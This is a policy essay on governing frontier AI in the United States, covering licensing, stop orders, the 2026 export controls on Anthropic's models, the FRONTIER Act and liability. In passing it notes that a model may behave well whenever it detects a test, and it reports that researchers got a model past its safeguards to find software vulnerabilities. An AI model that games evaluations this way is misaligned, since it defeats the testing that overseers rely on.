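The compute threshold is very low. About 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it, and at full speed they would need more than three years to perform 10^25 operations. A low threshold makes it harder to split a training run among small data centres, but it would also cover many universities and ordinary businesses. ControlAI would ban some kinds of AI whatever their size, including systems that improve or develop other AI systems. Taken literally, this ban would stop AI companies from using AI to write their own code. An expert board could order the shutdown of dangerous models.

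Full licensing returned to Congress on 3 December 2026, when Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bill as requiring approval before the release of any advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing and a new Commerce Department regulator overseeing it. Two rival bills, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, would also let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. But according to the Hoover Institution, the June 2026 executive order behind the administration's voluntary testing scheme expressly bars reading it as authorising mandatory licensing.

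### Four premises and the objections to them

The proposals differ in detail, but the argument for licensing frontier models generally relies on four premises:

1. Some releases cannot be undone.
2. Developers know more about their models than regulators do.
3. Tests can detect dangerous models.
4. A regulator can act on the results competently and in time.

In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of LLaMA, a language model. Anderljung and colleagues report that users had posted the weights on several websites within a week. An order issued after that could not have recalled the copies.

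The objection is that refusing one company a license may not keep an ability out of circulation. Examples that Anderljung and colleagues collected give this some support. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a language model that outperformed it, and other researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) argues that governments couldn't enforce licensing limits, and that restricting AI to a few licensed companies would stifle competition and create new risks, including security flaws that everyone shares.

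Supporters can reply that even a delay of a year or two is valuable if others use it to repair vulnerable software or to make DNA suppliers screen their orders. A licensing rule that can't be enforced could still stifle competition if honest small companies obey it while criminals and foreign developers ignore it. Kapoor and Narayanan seem right that licensing can't contain an ability permanently, but their title suggests a stronger conclusion.

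The best argument for a licence over a stop order is probably that it gives the company a reason to fill gaps in the evidence. Under a licence, the company has to justify releasing its model, so those gaps count against it. Under a stop order, the government has to justify blocking the model, and the same gaps help the company.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically and institutionally feasible. It finds problems with all four, because a rule may not match the harm it is meant to prevent, or may advance one value at the expense of another. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on the paper, suggests that incident reports and outside audits with government oversight could give officials much of the information they need without a drastic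 increase in capacity. This is persuasive for harms that a regulator can correct after the first reports, but much less so for model weights that can't be recalled once released, because the first incident report may arrive too late.

Testing a model before release may not reveal all its abilities or safety problems. Smith supports licensing but describes the science of AI evaluation as in its infancy. Even leading developers discover new abilities and safety problems after release. Customers can also add abilities by training a model further or giving it tools, so people may end up using a different model from the one a regulator tested. Anderljung and colleagues quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei saying that some of a model's abilities are discovered only after a million people have used it. If so, a regulator could not get all the relevant evidence before release.

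One reply is to license models in stages. A developer might first get permission to serve 10,000 users under close monitoring, then a million, with new tests after each major change. This would help with problems that appear in ordinary use, but less with a rare attempt to build a weapon, and not at all once the developer had published the weights. Another reply is that poor tests are a reason to refuse permission. That is consistent, but it could turn a licensing requirement into a ban without a vote in the legislature.

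Stanford HAI warns that a licensing system would need a dedicated agency and clear testing standards, which could take months or years to establish. It adds that a general AI regulator might duplicate or contradict the work of existing agencies. Smith suggests using the Commerce Department, which already works on AI testing and export controls, or the Energy Department, which has national laboratories and nuclear secrets to test models against. Either department would still face a shortage of experts, most of whom work in industry or universities. ControlAI would fund its agency with fees from the companies it regulates. This might solve the funding problem, but it might also make the agency reluctant to displease the companies that pay the fees.

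### Incumbents and open-weight models

Many critics fear that licensing would protect the companies that are already ahead. Altman's support for it in 2023 made this easy to believe, and *Frontier AI Regulation* had co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. If an application cost $10 million, it would take 0.05 per cent of yearly revenue from a company earning $20 billion, but 10 per cent from one earning $100 million. Established companies would also have more influence over the regulator, partly because it would rely on their expertise.

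Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen incumbents. They suggest using independent experts, subsidizing smaller applicants, and making regulators wait before taking jobs in the industry. A high computing threshold would also exempt most small companies, though a challenger would face the full cost of licensing just as it was catching up with the leaders. The leading companies' self-interest is a good reason not to let them write the tests, though it doesn't make the argument for licensing wrong.

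In the blog post *Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation*, Beren (2024) objects that few healthy industries need prior approval for everything they do. Beren credits open-source work with most of the recent progress in AI safety and would rather favour new entrants, because spreading power over AI more widely seems safer, but supports independent audits of frontier companies. Anderljung and colleagues also call open release an important public good, since it lets academics study large models and hold developers to account, but they would restrict it for models with potentially dangerous abilities.

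That compromise seems sensible but is difficult to turn into rules. Thousands of people may modify a published model, and an application licence like ControlAI's would require many of them to apply. A US licence for publishing weights might also face a free-speech challenge. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that licences for exporting encryption source code unconstitutionally restricted publication, although the court withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case. Model weights are less obviously expression than human-written code, so the outcome is hard to predict.

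### What an imperfect test would do

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which 10 are dangerous. A test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly fails 5 per cent of the safe ones. The regulator then refuses

(10 × 0.9) + (990 × 0.05) = 9 + 49.5 = 58.5 models,

or about 58. Only 9 of these are dangerous, so about 15 per cent of the refusals are right. One dangerous model passes.

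Most of the test's alarms are false because there are 99 safe models for every dangerous one. Catching every dangerous model would raise the share of correct refusals only to 17 per cent. To make half the refusals correct, the test would have to wrongly fail only about 0.9 per cent of safe models.

Licensing can be worthwhile even with a high rate of false alarms. The regulator refuses 5.5 safe models for each dangerous one it stops, so, leaving aside the cost of running the system, the policy is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than 5.5 times as much damage as refusing a safe model. That condition is easily met if a refusal means three months of further tests and a dangerous release might kill thousands of people. It may not be met if refusals are permanent and many "dangerous" models would have done only modest harm.

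Testing the refused models again would remove most of the false alarms. If the second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, about 8 dangerous models and 2 or 3 safe ones would still fail, making about 77 per cent of refusals correct. But the regulator would approve an average of 1.9 dangerous models instead of one. Independence is also doubtful, because a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass both.

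The regulator would have trouble finding out how well its test worked. With 20 applications a year and the same share of dangerous models, it would receive one dangerous model every five years, so confirming the 90 per cent figure from experience would take decades. Researchers can deliberately train dangerous models and count how many a test catches, but the result applies only to dangers they have thought of.

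### What drug and nuclear regulators knew

Drug regulation developed after disasters. In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent without checking whether the mixture was safe, and more than 100 people died. Congress passed a law the next year requiring companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. A company could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so this was not quite a licence.

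The agency could still use the 1938 law to make applicants supply better evidence. From 1960, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly found the application for the sedative thalidomide inadequate, which restarted the review period each time. She was concerned about weak data and later about nerve damage. Doctors did not show until late 1961 that the drug caused severe birth defects, which affected thousands of children in other countries. The case is the strongest historical support for putting the burden of proof on the applicant, because Kelsey largely kept the drug out of the United States without knowing its worst danger. In 1962 Congress required the FDA's positive approval before a drug could be sold, along with evidence that the drug works.

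AI regulators would have much weaker tests than drug regulators. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the FDA can be about 95 per cent confident that the reaction affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar patients. A drug company can observe those patients at once, but an AI regulator has only one world to observe and would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to be equally confident that the yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000. Unlike a drug, an AI model may also behave differently when it is being tested, and its users are more likely than patients to try to make it more dangerous.

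Nuclear power is a closer precedent, because the United States began licensing private reactors before any of them had caused a disaster. When Congress opened the industry to private companies in 1954, officials had about a dozen years of experience with experimental reactors. They understood the physics and the effects of radiation, but had no good estimate of how often a power reactor would fail. WASH-740, a 1957 government study, put the worst case at about 3,400 deaths but couldn't calculate its probability. The *Reactor Safety Study*, which estimated accident probabilities, came 18 years later. In the meantime, Congress capped the industry's liability.

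The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed the reactors, instead assumed that a serious accident would happen and made companies prepare for it by building containment structures and keeping reactors away from cities. A company needed a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld a construction permit for the Fermi reactor near Detroit, even though the commission had not yet settled whether the design was safe to run. Two dissenting justices worried that it would be hard to refuse an operating licence once the company had spent millions of dollars. The reactor got its licence and partly melted in 1966, without a significant release of radiation. An AI regulator would face similar pressure from a developer that had already spent billions of dollars on training. The commission also had the job of promoting nuclear power, and Congress split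 it up in 1974 partly because that job conflicted with regulating the industry.

AI regulators could likewise require containment without first estimating the risk. They could license a training run only if the developer isolated its agents, secured the weights and showed that it could shut the system down, all of which inspectors can check. This might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. But a reactor can supply electricity from inside its containment building, whereas a developer usually makes money from a model by giving millions of people access to it. Containment can make training and testing safer, but the decision to release a model would still depend on tests of what it can do.

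## Government power to stop a release

The United States has no law requiring a licence to release an AI model, so officials who think a model is too dangerous have to find another way to block it. In June 2026 the Trump administration used an export-control order against one company and asked another to hold its model back. Members of Congress have since proposed laws that would let the government issue stop orders but require it to give reasons.

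### Who has to prove what

A stop order puts the burden of proof on the government, which matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose everyone agrees that a model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. A licensing law that requires the developer to show with 95 per cent confidence that the model is safe would keep it off the market, while a law that lets the government stop only models that are more likely than not to be dangerous would allow it to stay on sale. The outcomes differ whenever the chance of danger is between 5 and 50 per cent.

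Who benefits from delay also depends on whether the developer needs a licence. A developer that needs one has to wait while officials study its model, but without a licence requirement, a model usually remains available while officials decide whether to stop it.

Legislators can make it easier for the government to stop a release by requiring officials to show only a "material risk" of a catastrophe, rather than prove that one is likely. A chance of 1 in 1,000 might be enough if a court considered it material.

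A stop order can also shift the burden of proving safety back to the company. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded Boeing's 787 after two battery failures that killed nobody. It told airlines to demonstrate that the batteries were safe before flying the aircraft again, which took about three months. The agency acted on near misses, much as an AI regulator would have to. But it had burnt batteries to examine, and Boeing could change the battery design. Officials who stop an AI model may find it much harder to specify what would make it safe enough to release again.

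### What the June executive order allowed

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose.

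The order sets no penalty for a developer that stays out of the scheme. It also states that nothing in the relevant section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This disclaimer means only that the section doesn't create a licensing power. Another clause preserves the authority departments already have under other laws, and a third prevents anyone from using the order to claim rights in court. The Commerce Department could therefore use its export-control powers without violating the order, and a company could not sue by citing the disclaimer.

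### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an *is-informed letter*, which tells a business that it now needs an export licence for something it could do without one before.

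The letter required a licence before Anthropic gave any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It didn't order Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could hardly ignore the letter, since a wilful violation of US export-control law can bring up to 20 years in prison.

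This was formally a licence requirement, because Anthropic could not serve foreign users if the department never replied, but it worked as a stop order against a product already on sale. That favoured the government, which could act at once and then leave the company to satisfy it.

The legal basis was open to challenge. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter relied on Commerce's powers to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and to require licences for particular exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had often sent such letters about chips, usually concerning specific customers, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls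 Directive”*.

Mayer Brown points out that using a model over the internet may not be an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power, though legislators sometimes spell out powers an agency already has. The military-intelligence ground seems an even weaker basis for controls on every foreign person, whatever their country.

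An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority. Such a challenge is difficult because the export-control statute exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review, so a challenger mostly has to show that the department went beyond its powers or violated the Constitution. The government can also argue that the case became moot once it lifted the controls.

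The two sides also disagreed about the danger. The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic says it tested at least eight other models, including weaker ones of its own, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers, but Anthropic was defending its own product. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Outsiders could not check either account because Commerce published neither its order nor its evidence when it acted.

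On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, and on 30 June he lifted the remaining restrictions on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

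The June directive was very easy to enforce. It named a company and stated what that company could not do, and violating it could lead to prison. But it lacked a public reason and a published test that another developer could use to avoid the same treatment.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked but did not order OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small set of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

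OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wrote that the government had requested this and that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". It argued that the delay kept useful tools from people defending computer systems, among others. It also reported that the model had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack on its own in the tests.

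Accounts differ slightly on who chose the customers. OpenAI wrote that it had *shared* the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were around 20 partners and that the government had *approved* them. Approval suggests that officials could remove a name from the list, while sharing it is consistent with a voluntary arrangement. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

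After more testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, OpenAI announced on 7 July that the model would be generally available two days later. A source told Curi that the administration had given the company a "green light". But a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

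### The charge of de facto licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says the official's statement describes the law but not what happened. It argues that the administration was deciding what standards the most capable models must meet, who could get early access and when the public could use them. No statute gave the administration authority to make these decisions. Agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, but the government did not publish it.

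The think tank argues that the export controls on Anthropic served as an implicit threat to every other developer. That is plausible, since a company that had just seen a rival lose its two best models overnight would think carefully before refusing a request. But the timing doesn't fully support the argument. The source who spoke to Axios said that OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models. The threat may have made refusal riskier, but it may not be why OpenAI first cooperated.

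US law sometimes treats a government threat like an order. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials cannot coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing someone else's speech on the government's behalf. OpenAI could try to extend that principle to pressure over a model release, but it would have to show that releasing a model is protected speech and that the government's request was really a threat. It would also have to be willing to sue an administration whose goodwill it needs for its next model, which probably explains better than the law does why nobody has tested the question.

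"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of what happened to these models in June. It is less clear whether a licensing system exists, because two cases don't show what would happen to a developer that released a comparable model without asking. This is harder to judge because the framework is unpublished.

The Center for American Progress is more worried about the secrecy than the restrictions. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. But it argues that without published rules, an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back a company's model while letting a favoured competitor release its own. It offers no evidence that either has happened. It proposes a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the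 courts and possibly a vote by Congress to override the decision.

### The "morally binding" pledge

Trump and the leaders of the largest US AI companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September. They agreed to voluntary safety standards, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the commitment as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

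The pledge has only some of the five parts of an enforceable rule. Its duty-holders are the companies that agreed to sign it, so a new or foreign developer has no obligations under it. Signing is the trigger, so a company's obligations don't depend on how dangerous its models are. A precise standard would make a broken promise easier to spot, but there would still be no authority to establish the breach and no penalty for it. "Morally binding" accurately describes a promise without a legal sanction, and a president's signature doesn't turn such a promise into law.

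Other laws could still penalise a company for breaking its commitments. If a company told customers that it was keeping the commitments when it wasn't, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat the statement as deceptive. If a company copied a commitment into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, the state could penalise it for failing to comply. A signatory can avoid both risks by keeping its public statements vague.

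The promises Anthropic made to end the export controls on its models in June are also vague, but they have more force than the September pledge. A company that breaks the pledge risks mainly embarrassment, whereas Anthropic could again lose the use of its best models. Lutnick expressly reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its promises. Commerce would decide for itself whether Anthropic had failed, though the department's power to impose the controls remains disputed.

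### Bills that would create a stop order

A statute could give the government a clear power to act and set out how companies can contest its decisions. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House by Representative Jay Obernolte, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use.

Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let a judge decide whether to block a release. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes the draft, which Politico obtained. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, have discussed a duty of care for developers and a government power to block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, found no published text of the Senate bill by mid-September.

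| | Export controls on Anthropic | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft | Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, on evidence from Commerce | The government; senators were still discussing how much power it would have |
| What it must show | A risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | That the model is unsafe |
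| How a company can object | Limited court review | Hearing within Commerce, then federal court | Before the judge, who rules on whether to stop the release | Challenge in federal court |
| Status | Lifted on 30 June 2026 | Introduced in July 2026; not yet law | Offered to lawmakers; public since October 2026 | Talks stalled in late September 2026 |

The SAFE AI Act, like the FRONTIER Act, would let the government block dangerous models. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would instead ban superintelligence and send developers who ignored the rules to prison for 20 years, according to TechSpot. Under a ban, prosecutors would have to prove that a company had built a superintelligence, but not that it was dangerous, because Congress would already have decided that.

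### How a FRONTIER Act order would work

The Secretary could begin with a *provisional order*, which would require only a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger was too urgent. The order would last at most 45 days.

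The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define that phrase. Federal contracting rules, which let agencies suspend a suspect contractor, define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief, so the government might not have to show that the danger is more likely than not. The Secretary would also choose the officer who hears the challenge to the Secretary's own order.

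To continue the restrictions, the Secretary would have to issue a *final order* before the provisional one lapsed, with a written finding that gives its factual basis and main reasons. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding on the current facts. Violating either order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring 10 years in prison.

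No court could review a provisional order until a final order was issued, unless the developer argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days and OpenAI's limited preview lasted 13, so under this bill both could have ended without a judge considering the evidence. A stop of two or three weeks can matter a great deal to a company whose rivals release new models every few months. A court could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

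The bill would have improved on the June directive in other ways. The Secretary would have to tell the company which conduct created the danger and what would end the order. Congress would get a copy within three days, and the public would get a redacted version of any final order. The restrictions could also be partial, for example covering only certain users, which might have prevented the accidental worldwide shutdown of Fable 5.

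It loosely defines *imminent catastrophic risk* as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to exist now, but the catastrophe could be years away. A model that gave a terrorist a small chance of making a weapon in 2030 might qualify today. Developers would argue that this reading deprives "imminent" of its ordinary meaning. Judges usually follow a definition that Congress has written, but since 2024 they have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear one.

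The bill would also complicate the defence Anthropic used in June, that other models could do the same thing. It excludes risks from information that the public can already get in similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model", a category that includes all the leading chatbots. Anthropic therefore could not have used GPT-5.5 to qualify for this exclusion. Another clause might have helped it more, because it covers help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available". Refusing to count other foundation models prevents a race in which every company justifies a dangerous ability by citing its competitors, but it could also let the government stop one model while equally capable ones stay on sale.

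If the Secretary has published methods for assessing the danger, the bill requires a technical assessment using those methods before a full finding. But it doesn't require the Secretary to publish any, so a Secretary who wanted more freedom could choose not to. Anthropic has proposed a possible starting point for judging techniques that get around a model's safeguards. It would score each technique on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were right.

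### Whether a court could apply the bill's risk test

The FRONTIER Act has a second, quite different test for the largest developers. They would have to hire independent verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department to report at least every six months on whether each developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as "risk mitigation adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits of a frontier model" in commercial use "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", taking into account the probability and magnitude of both.

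This cost-benefit calculation has two unknowns, the model's benefits and its expected harm. Suppose a model would produce $50 billion in benefits a year but could cause an event that kills a million people. At $13 million per death, that event would cost $13 trillion. The model passes if the yearly chance of the event is 1 in 1,000, for an expected loss of $13 billion, and fails if it is 1 in 100, for an expected loss of $130 billion. The break-even chance is about 1 in 260. A verifier who can't distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000 can't determine whether the model passes, even if everyone agrees on the benefits.

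A company can also pass the test while ignoring a cheap precaution. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would halve the danger in the first case, preventing an expected $6.5 billion in losses a year. The model already passes, so the definition doesn't require the safeguard. American negligence law has a better test. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. That comparison still needs a probability, but even if the estimate here were 100 times too high, the safeguard would prevent $65 million in expected losses a year, which is more than it costs.

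A court would rarely have to apply the FRONTIER Act's definition directly. The bill penalises conduct such as failing to hire a verifier, denying it access or misreporting its findings, but not failing the test. A developer with a bad report could therefore comply by disclosing it properly, unless Commerce's regulations also required it to fix the problems. The definition would matter more in a dispute over a verifier's licence, which Commerce would have to revoke in some cases if models the verifier had approved fell short.

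In such a dispute, a judge would probably check whether officials considered the evidence and explained their reasoning, without recalculating the odds. The Supreme Court took this approach in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), a case about the long-term storage of nuclear waste. It held that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A court could therefore use the definition to catch sloppy or dishonest reasoning, but not to decide reliably whether a particular model's benefits exceed its risks.

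The stop order doesn't depend on this balance of benefits and dangers. The Secretary could stop a model whose benefits outweighed its dangers if the danger met the definition of an emergency. A verifier could also fail a model that the Secretary had no power to stop.

### Going to a judge first

Anthropic's draft would give officials less power to stop a model on their own. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers periodically. They would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report a serious danger to the department, which would then have to take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, TechSpot reports. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

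The draft follows what Anthropic asked for in its June statement, on the day an unexplained order shut down its models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also has an obvious interest in making another sudden shutdown harder, which is a reason to read the draft carefully, though having been subject to such an order may also have taught it what is wrong with one.

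Court approval need not take long. In other kinds of cases, federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, even without hearing the other side if the danger is urgent. These orders normally expire within 14 days unless the judge extends them. Preparing technical evidence could take longer, and delay would be most serious if a company was about to publish model weights, which nobody could recall. A law could allow both fast action and court review by letting the Secretary stop a model for a few days and requiring a judge's approval after that. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days seem hard to justify when courts already handle emergencies faster.

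A judge would be more independent than a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary, but would know no more about the probability of a catastrophe. If the law let the government block any model that *could* kill 50 people, Commerce might win almost every case, because nearly any capable model could do so through some unlikely chain of events. If Commerce had to show that the deaths were probable, it might lose even when the danger was serious. The drafters would have to choose a level of risk between those extremes, or at least tell the judge what evidence is enough.

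Either bill would also limit the government's other ways of stopping a model. Anthropic's draft would prevent any other department from suspending one. Under the FRONTIER Act, even the president could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's procedure, and a developer could sue over any restriction that bypassed it. But the June letter was based on the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain Anthropic's models. Commerce could cite that reason again and argue that the FRONTIER Act didn't apply. A developer would then have to persuade a court that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real motive.

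## Liability and insurance for a catastrophe

Licences and stop orders both need an official who can judge a model before it does harm. Liability leaves that judgement to the company, which usually knows more about its model and has to pay if it is wrong. This works fairly well for injuries a company can afford to compensate, but poorly for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it. Legal scholars have proposed larger damages and compulsory insurance to deal with this problem.

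### How a lawsuit deters

Parents in North Carolina are suing Google, alleging that its AI in school triggered a mental-health crisis in their 13-year-old daughter. She had spent months discussing suicidal thoughts with it (Love, 2026, *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says*).

To win a negligence claim, a family must show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Suppose a chatbot seriously injures one child a year, every family sues and is awarded $10 million, and a safeguard costing $2 million a year would prevent half of these injuries. The safeguard would save the company an average of $5 million a year in damages, so the company has a financial reason to adopt it without a regulator requiring it. But if only one injured family in ten sues, the saving falls to $500,000 and the company no longer has that reason.

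A company may respond to this threat before any court rules against it. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death, and the company launched parental controls the next month, though the timing doesn't prove that the suit was the reason. More families have sued since, and Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group, announced three more suits against OpenAI on 16 October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Chatbot companies also have fewer defences than social-media companies. According to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026), courts have refused to give chatbots the protection of Section 230, a 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

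### When the company cannot pay

The economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), identified four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than officials do. It can also be cheaper to run, because courts deal only with accidents that happen. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might do, or when its victims probably wouldn't sue. Shavell concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation in important respects.

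His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts this into mathematics. A company spends *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*.

The company owns assets *y*, and its victims sue with probability *q*. It therefore minimises

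*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. Harm beyond what the company owns has no effect on its decision.

Suppose an AI disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening and would cost $500 billion. The company that might cause it has $50 billion, and a precaution costing $1 billion would halve the chance. If victims are certain to sue, the precaution reduces the expected loss by

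- 0.005 × $500 billion = $2.5 billion for society
- 0.005 × $50 billion = $0.25 billion for the company.

The company declines the precaution, although it is worth two and a half times its cost. If victims were only 50% likely to sue, the company's saving from the precaution would fall to $0.125 billion. The company would then need at least $200 billion at stake before the precaution paid for itself.

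A regulator could require the precaution if it knew about it. In Shavell's model, the regulator can't tell how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Combining regulation with liability is usually best. The regulator can then set a lower standard, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies to exceed it. But if companies have too few assets, or victims are too unlikely to sue, liability adds nothing and only regulation makes companies take precautions.

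Some AI companies are much richer than the one in the example. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers whether developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Trout was less sure about start-ups such as Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026.

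A company that stood to lose $1.75 trillion would buy the precaution in the example. But victims can't collect compensation from a company's market value, which would probably collapse after a disaster. The disaster could also be much larger. At the value US agencies put on a life, a million deaths would cost more than seven times what Anthropic was worth.

### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. Weil would make companies pay for that risk before such a disaster happens. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that reveals a risk of an uninsurable disaster, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk.

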